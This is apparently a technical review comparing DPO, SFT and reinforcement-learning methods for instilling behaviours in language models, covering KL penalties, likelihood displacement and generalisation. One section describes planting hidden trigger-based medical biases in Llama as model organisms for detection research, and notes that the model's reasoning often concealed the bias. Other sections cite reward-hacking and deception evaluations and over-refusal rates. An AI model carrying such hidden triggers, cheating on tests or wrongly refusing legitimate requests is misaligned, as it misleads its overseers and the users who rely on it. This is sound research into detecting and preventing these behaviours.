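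Whether developers use a KL penalty depends mainly on the kind of reward. A learned reward model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses, so developers have a reason to keep the policy close to the reference model. A rule that checks a mathematical answer is harder to exploit, and many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty to allow faster learning. Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, still applies the penalty in the loss with a default β of 0.05, though individual runs can set β to zero, as the OLMo-2-7B run did.

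Recent recipes for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have dropped the KL penalty entirely. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final version left it out. Mohsin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when training models to resist pressure from users, but kept a fairly strong anchor.

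These recipes still limit how much each update changes the model. The software that generates responses often runs a slightly older copy of the policy or calculates probabilities a little differently from the training software, and these differences accumulate in long tasks. TMax training became less stable on tasks with more than ten assistant turns, but not on tasks with fewer than five. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi therefore discards updates from tokens whose probability differs too much between the two copies. This keeps each update close to the policy that produced the data, but many small updates can still carry the model far from the original. Without a reference penalty, any remaining tendency to stay near the original model must come from other parts of training, such as learning from the policy's own responses.

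## Installing the target behaviour

After training, a developer needs to know whether the model shows the target behaviour in its own responses, whether it also does so where it should not, and what it has got worse at. DPO computes its loss and margin on stored responses, so they do not measure any of this. The average reward in a reinforcement learning run does reflect the model's own responses, but only on the training prompts, and it is only as accurate as the reward function.

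### Three planted biases

A model organism is a language model trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods of finding it. *How to train your model organism* compares DPO with SFT for creating model organisms and does not test reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show one of three biases when answering medical exam questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choosing aggressive treatment if the patient was 19, 23 or 28, or choosing a low dose if the patient was Asian.

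Each training set had 1,500 questions with the trigger, such as a female patient, and 500 counterfactual questions in which the patient belonged to another group. The biased answer was the target for SFT and the chosen response for DPO on trigger questions, and the medically correct answer filled both roles on counterfactual questions. In half of the trigger questions, the biased answer was also medically correct. If it had always been correct, a model could have fitted the data without learning the bias, and if it had always been wrong, training would have reduced medical accuracy more.

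The training responses were bare answer choices, but in the tests the model reasoned step by step before answering, so the bias had to appear in a form of output absent from the training data. For age and race, a run passed if the model gave the biased answer on at least 60% of 50 trigger questions and at most 30% of 50 counterfactual ones. For gender, the thresholds were 75% and 5%. The researchers then measured the passing models' accuracy on 100 general medical questions as a share of the original model's accuracy.

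| Bias | Biased answers before training (trigger / counterfactual) | SFT runs that passed | DPO runs that passed | Medical accuracy kept after SFT | Medical accuracy kept after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30% / 23% | 9 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 74.1% | 87.5% |
| Race | 26% / 24% | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| Gender | 4% / 2% | 8 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 79.1% | 96.0% |

DPO's advantages of 0.134, 0.097 and 0.169 therefore measure how much less performance it lost than SFT. With the age bias, SFT reduced the original accuracy by about a quarter and DPO by about an eighth. Models lost less outside medicine, keeping 93% to 97% of their original MMLU score after SFT and 97% to 98% after DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, they kept at least 98% after either method. The usable learning rates were up to ten times lower for DPO than for SFT, so smaller updates may explain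 part of DPO's better retention.

The researchers found a similar pattern in an older set of 80 models, which were copies of Gemma-2-2B. Another group had used SFT to teach each copy a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, with a single "yes" or "no" as each training response. These models kept 86% of the original model's MT-Bench score, and DPO retraining on the same rules significantly improved their conversation and MMLU scores. Measuring only how often a model shows the target behaviour would miss such damage. Two models from a third set each showed their planted habit about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

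Reading a model's written reasoning can also fail to reveal the behaviour. When the medical models chose the biased answer, their reasoning relied on the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%.

### The extra term in the DPO loss

The loss in these DPO runs was the plain DPO loss plus half of the SFT loss on the chosen response. The SFT term directly favours raising that response's probability. The researchers also trained with the same settings without this term.

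| Bias | Extra term | Biased answers, trigger | Biased answers, counterfactual | Responses with no readable answer | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | no | 17% | 15% | 43% | 1 of 12 |
| Age | yes | 63% | 34% | 0.5% | 2 of 12 |
| Race | no | 17% | 11% | 70% | 0 of 6 |
| Race | yes | 65% | 26% | 2% | 5 of 6 |
| Gender | no | 68% | 8% | 18% | 1 of 6 |
| Gender | yes | 86% | 2% | 1% | 6 of 6 |

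For age and race, plain DPO at the higher learning rates produced models that looped on one token or stopped after a few words. At the lower learning rates, the models wrote normally but did not learn the bias. Their counterfactual rates fell below those of the original model, probably because many responses contained no answer rather than because the training controlled where the bias appeared. Adding an SFT term made the age bias common, but the bias also spread to older patients, and most settings still failed. The study therefore supports combining DPO with some SFT, rather than using DPO alone.

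Mixing ordinary chat data into the training set also stabilised plain DPO, with trigger rates of 60% for age and 51% for race. But the paper advises against it because the chat data changed the style of the models' reasoning. Among SFT models with the gender bias, chat data raised the share of medical accuracy they kept from 79% to 96%, but lowered it from 74% to 71% among those with the age bias. A developer who cares more about accuracy than style might still want to try it.

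### A KL penalty on supervised fine-tuning

The researchers suspected that DPO retained more medical accuracy because it has a built-in constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. To test this, they added a reverse KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to the SFT loss. The penalty helped to install two of the biases, raising the number of settings that passed from 1 to 3 of 12 for age and from 1 to 3 of 6 for race, while gender stayed at 3 of 6. It did not reproduce DPO's better retention, as the share of medical accuracy kept changed by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009, compared with DPO's advantage over plain SFT of 0.09 to 0.12 in the same comparison.

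These averages are imprecise because so few models passed. For the age bias, the 95% interval around DPO's retained accuracy of 0.85 is plus or minus 0.415. The penalty also applied only to the tokens of the training responses, which were bare answer choices, so it did not directly restrain the reasoning that the model wrote in the tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the anchor in reinforcement learning, which covers everything the policy writes during training.

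### Merging back towards the original model

A developer can also undo part of the training afterwards, by averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

merged weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · trained weights

The researchers applied this to their DPO models with q between 0.5 and 0.9. One model with the age bias showed it on about three quarters of trigger questions both before merging and at a q of 0.8, but the bias fell below the threshold at 0.6. As q decreased, the share of medical accuracy retained rose from 82% to 97%, though some of that recovery may have come after the bias had become too weak.

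Among the models that passed, merging raised the average medical accuracy kept from 87.5% to 92.1% for age. It made little difference for gender (96.0% to 96.9%) and race (98.8% to 98.0%), where DPO had done less damage. Many merged models no longer showed enough of the bias, so only 13 of 135 passed for age, 24 of 90 for race and 21 of 90 for gender. Trying several values of q requires no further training. The study did not merge SFT models, so it is unclear whether merging would close the gap between the two methods.

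### DPO, PPO and GRPO on social bias

Comparisons that include reinforcement learning are less thorough about side effects. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training, to give less prejudiced responses. The roughly 21,000 prompts included questions about social groups, opening words of social media comments and ambiguous scenarios. DPO used the IPO loss and pairs of favourable and unfavourable responses, most of them written by larger language models. PPO and GRPO used only the prompts and a small reward model that scored responses for bias. All three methods had the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. The paper gives no KL coefficient, so the strength of any anchor is unknown.

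Two of the tests, BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, measure the toxicity of free text. BBQ contains questions about ambiguous situations in which the correct answer is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was the check for lost knowledge.

| Training | BOLD toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | BBQ correct | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0293 | 0.0282 | 27.5% | 38.4% |
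| DPO variant (IPO) | 0.0222 | 0.0234 | 28.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO on pairs from the policy | 0.0290 | 0.0261 | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| PPO | 0.0268 | 0.0262 | 30.0% | 39.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.0243 | 0.0242 | 27.8% | 38.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 31.2% | 39.4% |
| GRPO, other reward model | 0.0219 | 0.0223 | 31.0% | 40.6% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 37.8% | 41.4% |

With groups of four, GRPO did significantly better than IPO and PPO on all three bias tests, with no loss on TruthfulQA. With groups of two, however, it did slightly worse than IPO on every bias test. With a different reward model, trained on human labels, GRPO and IPO were almost level on toxicity, though GRPO kept its lead on BBQ.

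Reddy and colleagues attribute GRPO's success to comparing responses within a group, and note that DPO on the policy's own pairs changed little. But larger groups also give the model more responses to learn from. With groups of four, GRPO trained on four responses per prompt and PPO on one. A fairer test would give both methods the same total number of responses.

Even with groups of four, GRPO left more than two thirds of the BBQ answers wrong, so the steady TruthfulQA score is little evidence about the side effects of fully installing the behaviour. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO again gave the lowest toxicity, but BBQ accuracy fell under every method, and most under GRPO (from 48.7% to 47.2%). They suggest that the training set had too few ambiguous scenarios for this model. TruthfulQA accuracy stayed at 95.5% under every method.

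Some of the trained Phi-2's responses avoid prejudice by not addressing what the prompt says or asks. Given a remark about a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO model wrote about a friend who had served in the US Army. Asked to fill a blank with "he/she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues consider the second response a desirable way to avoid assuming a gender, and cite the TruthfulQA score as evidence that the model still understands prompts. But TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions do not test whether free text stays on the subject, and the reward model scored only bias.

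Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, compared DPO and PPO on a more easily checked behaviour, writing poems and slogans to strict formats. They used Baichuan2-33B and describe PPO with the standard KL penalty. PPO scored higher on six of seven measures, including tone pattern (0.82 against 0.75) and title (1.00 against 0.78), while DPO was slightly better at producing the right number of lines (0.93 against 0.91). Both methods improved on the original model on every measure. The comparison did not test whether either method reduced performance on other tasks.

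### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen response less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. This effect is called likelihood displacement. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected response by 10. The margin is then 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.40, but the chosen response is only a twentieth as probable as before.

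Yan and colleagues explain this through the loss's sensitivity to each probability. The derivative for the rejected response is larger than that for the chosen one by a factor of

π(chosen) / π(rejected)

When the rejected response is a hundred times less probable than the chosen one, the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability than to the same change in the chosen one's. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually turns into suppressing rejected responses. The chosen responses share many tokens with the rejected ones, so they become less probable too, and probability moves to responses outside the data.

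The imbalance disappears, however, when the derivatives are taken with respect to log-probabilities, which the implicit rewards use. The two derivatives are then equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients are balanced, but DPO's gradients are balanced in the same way with respect to its implicit rewards.

The argument about shared tokens is more convincing. A neural network uses the same parameters for different responses, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of a similar chosen one. The loss does not correct this while the margin between the two is growing.

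Yan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it to two responses that were not in the preference pairs. This happened over as many as 2,000 passes through the same pairs, far more than a normal DPO run. The effect was mildest when both responses in a pair were fairly probable at the start, as they would be if the policy had written them.

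To test this on language models, they trained two sizes of Baichuan2 on mathematics problems. In some runs, the policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. In others, the chosen solution came from the dataset, the rejected one came from another model, or both. GPT-4 also graded the results, and the table gives the share of solutions that received full marks.

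| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Policy | Policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Policy | Other model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Other model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Training on the policy's own pairs worked best for both models, and it also lowered the probability of the rejected responses most slowly. The 13B results fit the explanation well. But for the 33B model, pairs written entirely by others did almost as well as the policy's own and better than either mixture, which the explanation does not predict.

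Yan and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a smaller β for the rejected response, which helped up to a point in their poem task. The other is an SFT term like the one in the model-organism study.

In a customer-service task, displacement coincided with a collapse in performance. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to use software tools while talking to simulated customers. Tang built 161 preference pairs by finding the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, and used the successful attempt's next action as the chosen response. Tang tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length, and gives details of three.

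| β | Learning rate | Steps | Log-ratio of chosen response | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | best average reward |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking reward fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe losses in airline and retail tasks |

The worst run had the largest margin and ranked the most pairs correctly. By Tang's definition, a log-ratio of −1.16 means the correct actions were about a third as probable as under the reference model. The first two runs differ only in length, so 50 more steps were enough to cause the problem. Across all 16 combinations, the sign of the chosen response's log-ratio was a better guide to performance than the margin. This does not prove that displacement caused the losses, because longer or faster training can damage a model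 in other ways.

The best run raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355. Tang picked that run for its results on the tasks that had supplied the training pairs, so some of this small gain may be due to chance.

### A wide margin without the behaviour

DPO can also fail when the chosen response does gain probability. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In the second, the chosen response in each pair was a refusal, and the rejected response was the harmful one the model had given. After 153 steps with β at 0.1, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with a margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

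The implicit reward of the chosen responses had risen by 0.85. With β at 0.1, their log-probability rose by 8.5, which makes a refusal about 5,000 times as probable as before. A response that started at one in ten million would still occur only once in 2,000 attempts. The gain may also fall mostly on later tokens, while the model's behaviour depends mainly on the first few, where it starts either to refuse or to comply. Spread over a refusal of 50 tokens, 8.5 is only 0.17 per token. DPO computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens of the stored response, so training can make the rest of a refusal much more likely without making the model begin one.

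Menezes and colleagues then used SFT. Their second-generation model refused 1% to 3% of harmful requests before this stage and 97.2% of 218 harmful requests afterwards. The DPO run above used an earlier model, and the SFT stage used more than 1,500 refusals written for the purpose, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two methods.

A trained behaviour can easily spread to the wrong prompts. An early version of one model refused all 16 harmful test requests but also half of the 34 legitimate ones. Raising the share of general examples in the training data from 11% to 49% cut wrongful refusals to 24%, and adding examples of helping people in a crisis cut them to 12%. On a larger test, the final model wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate requests. Its score for following exact formatting instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%.

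Free generation also needs testing with the prompt the deployed system will use. Tang trained an early version on pairs that lacked the planning instructions the agent received in use, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

### Behaviours that the policy rarely produces

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy writes, so if the reward is 1 for showing the behaviour and 0 otherwise, GRPO learns nothing from a group without an example. For a behaviour with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains at least one example is

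1 − (1 − p)^G

Before training, the Llama model in the model-organism study gave the biased answer to 4.4% of the trigger questions for gender. At that rate, a group of 4 answers would include a biased one 16% of the time, and a group of 64 would 94% of the time. But 4.4% is an average, so the behaviour could still be almost absent on some prompts, and those prompts would contribute nothing.

Very rare behaviours may never appear in the sampled responses. Mytsyk and colleagues used 800 training prompts and groups of 64 responses, so one pass over the prompts produces 51,200 responses. A behaviour with a one-in-10,000 chance per response would occur about five times, while one with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never occur. The KL penalty also holds back rare responses, whether they are desirable or nonsense.

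Few studies have measured this failure directly. The GRPO run in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* started slowly, which fits this explanation, because the original model tended to correct the errors it was supposed to endorse. The run did eventually begin to learn.

A graded reward can help. Reddy and colleagues point out that if all the responses in a group are prejudiced, the least prejudiced one still gets a positive advantage, so the policy can improve step by step. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this signal strong even when the differences are tiny. Scores of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 give the last response an advantage of 1.73, the same as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The division also amplifies the reward model's errors. Their reward model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with an independent measure of attacks on social groups, so some small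 differences within a group are probably noise.

DPO has the same limit when the pairs come from the policy's own outputs. Tang could build pairs only for tasks the model had succeeded at least once. In the telecom tasks, about half of the attempts used all 50 steps to look up information and never reached an action. The pairs did not directly train the model to correct this failure, and telecom results barely changed. Tang suggests SFT on examples of when to stop searching and act.

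If the preference pairs are written by other people or models, the model being trained doesn't have to produce the target behaviour itself. DPO with the extra SFT term raised the rate of gender-biased answers to trigger questions from 4% to 86% on average. Before reinforcement learning, a short SFT stage can make the behaviour common enough to reward. If it raises the rate from 0.1% to 5% of responses, the share of eight-response groups with at least one example rises from under 1% to 34%.

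## Results on unfamiliar prompts and tasks

A developer can test only a small sample of the prompts that users will write, so it matters how training changes the model on prompts unlike those in the training data. The term "out-of-distribution" covers three kinds of shift. Suppose a developer has trained a model to keep correct trivia answers when a user objects. A test could use new prompts for the same task, such as new trivia questions or differently worded objections; the same behaviour in a new domain, such as a disputed answer about medicine or law; or a different task with no dispute, such as writing a program.

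Developers usually want the target behaviour to appear on new prompts and in new domains. On a different task, the behaviour is often inappropriate, and any change is a side effect, though sometimes a welcome one. An average over all three kinds of shift could combine good transfer with serious damage, so the results below need to be separated by kind.

### Evidence from 2023 and 2024

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on summarisation and instruction following. PPO with a learned reward model performed better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, but its output was less varied. The comparison did not include DPO.

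Two papers from 2024 gave reasons to expect DPO to generalise worse than PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues showed that DPO can move probability to responses outside its preference data, as in the three-answer example above. PPO also beat DPO in their dialogue and programming tests. Their argument concerns unfamiliar responses, which can occur even on a training prompt. On an unfamiliar prompt, every response is outside the data, so DPO's effect depends entirely on how the network generalises.

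In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Lin, Seto and colleagues compared how well DPO's implicit reward and a separately trained reward model predict which of two responses people would prefer. They report that the two fitted the training data about equally well, but that on test data from other sources the implicit reward was 3% less accurate than the separate model on average and 7% less accurate at worst. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because PPO uses its reward model to score responses to training prompts, not when the finished policy answers an unfamiliar one.

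### DPO and PPO on the same test sets

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the EACL computational linguistics conference, compared the answers of models trained with DPO and PPO. Both models started from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. The training data combined about 9,700 general preference examples with 10,800 about safety. PPO used a reward model trained on these preferences and a KL penalty with a β of 0.4, while DPO used a β of 0.1.

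The study also included KTO and ORPO, two methods related to DPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and ORPO combines an SFT loss with a preference loss and has no reference model. Another comparison used best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generated 16 answers and PPO's reward model selected one, with no further training of the policy.

The familiar test prompts came from the two training datasets, AlpacaFarm for general instructions and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmful requests. New general instructions came from AlpacaEval, and new harmful requests came from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Sequential Instructions contained harder versions of familiar prompts. Another set consisted of requests to summarise Reddit posts. This was close to a new task because summaries made up only about 0.7% of the general training prompts. No test set changed only the domain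 while keeping the behaviour the same.

A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, compared most answers with a reference answer. The table shows how often models trained with each method gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and how often their answers to ordinary requests were at least as factual as the reference. All figures are for a sampling temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged.

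| Training | Unsafe, familiar | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Unsafe, DataAdvisor | Factual, familiar | Factual, AlpacaEval | Factual, Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 62.6% | 82.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% |
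| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% |

DPO and PPO generalised safe behaviour to new harmful requests far better than the other methods. DPO did better than PPO on BeaverTails, but it had also learned the behaviour more thoroughly on familiar requests, so this alone doesn't show that it generalises better. SFT's poor safety results are weak evidence about the method, because its training included no safety data.

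Comparing PPO with best-of-16 is more informative because both used the same reward model. On DataAdvisor, 73.9% of best-of-16 answers were unsafe, compared with 2.0% of PPO answers. Best-of-16 could select only from the SFT model's answers, most of which were unsafe. PPO training changed the answers the model produced, even on prompts it had not trained on.

DPO's advantage did not hold for Qwen2, the study's other model, which has no PPO results. Qwen2 trained with DPO gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of familiar harmful requests and about 42% of the requests in each unfamiliar set. KTO had transferred worse than DPO in LLaMA-7B but transferred better in Qwen2, with unsafe answers to 1.7% of familiar requests and about 16% to 17% of unfamiliar ones. These figures show that how well safety transfers under DPO depends heavily on the model, although Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs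 as consistent across both models.

The results for factual quality are less certain. In the table, DPO scores 7 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval and 10 points higher on Sequential Instructions, and the paper concludes that DPO and KTO generalise best on this measure. However, its appendix contains two sets of results that conflict for PPO at a temperature of 0.1. In one, PPO scores 58.9% on AlpacaEval and 74.5% on Sequential Instructions. In the other, PPO's error rates imply scores of 65.7% and 84.2%, slightly above DPO's 63.4% and 82.7%. The two sets agree for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO.

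The same conflict affects conciseness. In one set of results, PPO's AlpacaEval answers were at least as concise as the reference 58% of the time, against 32% for DPO. The other set implies only 17% for PPO. The two sets may describe different PPO models, since an older PPO model from AlpacaFarm's developers tended to write long answers. The study does not establish which method is more factual or more concise on new prompts. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on conciseness only 63% of the time, compared with 98% on safety.

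DPO had a clearer advantage in proactivity, which measures whether a refusal also offers guidance or a safe alternative. DPO scored 63% on BeaverTails and 75% on DataAdvisor, while PPO scored 46% and 33%. Janiak and colleagues link this advantage to DPO's longer answers, which are less welcome for ordinary questions. The combined diversity scores on AlpacaEval were almost equal, at 0.52 for DPO and 0.54 for PPO.

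DPO and PPO also performed almost equally on the Reddit summaries. An automatic classifier rated 81.2% of DPO's summaries and 80.5% of PPO's as factual, and about 53% of each method's summaries were at least as concise as the reference. DPO's tendency towards long answers therefore had little effect on this task.

The study also reports generalisation gaps, meaning the score on familiar prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones. These gaps are hard to interpret because each test set has its own reference answers. For example, DPO's factuality score was higher on the harder instructions (85.0%) than on familiar prompts (76.5%), probably because the reference answers for the harder instructions were easier to match. Comparing methods within one test set is therefore safer than comparing one method across test sets.

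During PPO training, Janiak and colleagues tuned the KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because refusals of harmless requests rose steeply at higher values. In this case, limiting drift helped to stop refusal, the target behaviour, from spreading to harmless requests.

### How rejected responses affect new prompts

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separately tracked the effects of the chosen and rejected responses in DPO's preference pairs throughout training to find out which matter more on new prompts.

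They first trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to prompts outside the training data. Then they returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether each part of the next update would make those final answers more or less probable. The score for one part of the loss is

score = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

Here L_end is the negative log-probability of the final answers, L_part is the chosen or rejected part of the DPO loss, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A positive score means that a small update on that part makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the scores for the two parts sum to the score for the whole loss.

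The DPO runs used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, two small open models, and preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen responses pushed Pythia towards its final answers, and the rejected responses did not clearly do so. But on prompts from another dataset of requests for help, the chosen responses pushed towards the final answers early in training while the rejected ones pushed away from them. Later the roles reversed, and the rejected responses had the most influence on the answers. Qwen showed a similar reversal on these prompts.

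This finding concerns new prompts for a similar task, not new domains or different tasks. It suggests that rejected responses deserve as much care as chosen ones, because their influence may be hard to see on prompts like those in training. The length of the run also matters, because the effects of chosen and rejected responses differ between early and late training.

A positive score means only that the model eventually came to favour an answer, not that the answer is good. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the part that pushed the model away from its final answers, either the rejected part early in training or the chosen part later. Both changes lowered the model's win rate, so the opposing part was useful, probably because it restrained the other.

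They then built a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from chosen to rejected responses during training. On AlpacaEval, it had a higher win rate than standard DPO for three models, averaged over three training runs each. This supports the idea that the balance between the two should change during training, but the schedule gives developers more settings to tune.

In both PPO and GRPO, updates that raised the probability of well-scored output moved the model towards its final answers, while updates that lowered the probability of badly scored output largely cancelled this movement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second kind of update keeps the policy exploring alternatives, but one cannot tell from the scores alone whether it finds better ones. The analysis covers the clipped part of the objective and does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty.

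### Transfer from one domain to others

The strongest evidence of transfer to new domains comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. The conversations tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and each came with criteria for a good response, which were used to set the reward.

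These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. On held-out conversations of the same type, the model trained with the added conversations scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

The researchers then ran 53 other evaluations on deception, reward hacking, safety, health advice and related subjects. The trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average difference across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

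Such a broad set could overlap with the training domains, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with one significant decline. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Another model, trained without conversations about health or science, still improved on health evaluations.

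Rewarding good conduct in the conversations was essential to the transfer. To test whether the conversations alone could explain the gains, the researchers trained another model on them but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas the original reward produced significant gains on seven.

The trained model was also harder to steer towards harm with a prompt. An instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so training had not made the model generally unresponsive to instructions.

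The experiment did not test DPO, and the trained models and the baseline all used reinforcement learning, so the results cannot show whether DPO would transfer as well or how much a KL anchor contributes. They show that rewarding a few traits in one domain can change behaviour in others. The count of 44 out of 53 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some evaluations measure similar things and the reported error bars reflect variation between test samples rather than between repeated training runs.

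### Losses on outside code benchmarks

Training with GRPO and an explicit KL penalty can also make a model worse at tasks similar to those it was trained on. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or programming. Each run penalised divergence from a fixed reference model, with β between 0.003 and 0.005. They tested the models on other benchmarks in the same broad area.

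After training on school mathematics, scores improved in 58 of 72 combinations of model, group size, benchmark and scoring method. After training on science questions, they improved in 28 of 72, and after training on programming, in 17 of 36. The programming tests were MBPP (short problems), APPS (introductory problems) and Codeforces (competition problems).

Nemotron-Mini-4B, the middle-sized model, did much worse on APPS and Codeforces after the programming runs. With four responses per group, the average share of single attempts that solved a problem fell from 8.79% to 6.28% on APPS, a relative loss of 29%, and from 3.33% to 2.30% on Codeforces, a relative loss of 31%. Results were similar with eight responses per group. The Codeforces figures are imprecise because that test has only 198 problems, whereas APPS has 1,000.

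Ghosh and colleagues describe the KL divergence in the programming runs as bounded, with no clear sign of instability, so a developer watching only for a sudden rise in KL would have had little warning of Nemotron's losses. The other two models were trained under the same penalty, and both improved on Codeforces.

One possible explanation is the reward, which gave 1.0 point for passing all the tests but up to 2.1 more for reasonably complex code, valid syntax and the right format. Restricting training to the first and last two layers of the network raised Nemotron's APPS score to 10.13%, above its level before GRPO. Doubling the reward for correct code raised it slightly further, to 10.35%. Combining the new reward with limits on which weight matrices could change gave 11.83%. Codeforces scores recovered only to between 2.8% and 3.2%. Ghosh and colleagues tested these changes on the benchmarks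 that had revealed the problem, so the recovery may be smaller on other code.

After the science runs, a stronger KL penalty reduced the drop in Nemotron's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score fell from 14.20% to 12.43% with β at 0.003, but only to 13.79% with β at 0.01. Training fewer layers with the weaker penalty worked almost as well, giving 13.53%. A stronger KL penalty can therefore reduce score losses on outside tests, but it is one of several ways to do so.

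### Why a small average KL does not guarantee safe transfer

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is an average over the training prompts:

penalty = β · average over training prompts x of KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here π(·|x) is the policy's distribution over responses to prompt x. A prompt that never appears in training contributes nothing to the average, but updates still affect the model's answers to it because the same network handles every prompt. DPO's loss likewise covers only the prompts in its preference pairs.

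Even for prompts in the training data, an average can hide large changes. Suppose that 1% of the training prompts involve code, and that the KL divergence is 5 nats on those prompts and 0.02 nats on the rest. The average is about 0.07 nats, which is low even though the model's behaviour on code could have changed greatly.

In their objective, Ghosh and colleagues also average the penalty over the tokens of each response. A small divergence of 0.005 nats per token therefore adds up to 2.5 nats over a response of 500 tokens.

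A developer could instead measure the KL divergence on the unfamiliar prompts themselves. This would help, but a small value would still not rule out serious harm. If an outcome has probability q under the reference model and p under the policy, the KL divergence must be at least

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

Nemotron's success rate on APPS fell from 0.0879 to 0.0628. If every problem had the same chance of success, a divergence of about 0.004 nats per response would be enough to cause this loss. Correct programs were already rare, so making them rarer changes the overall distribution very little.

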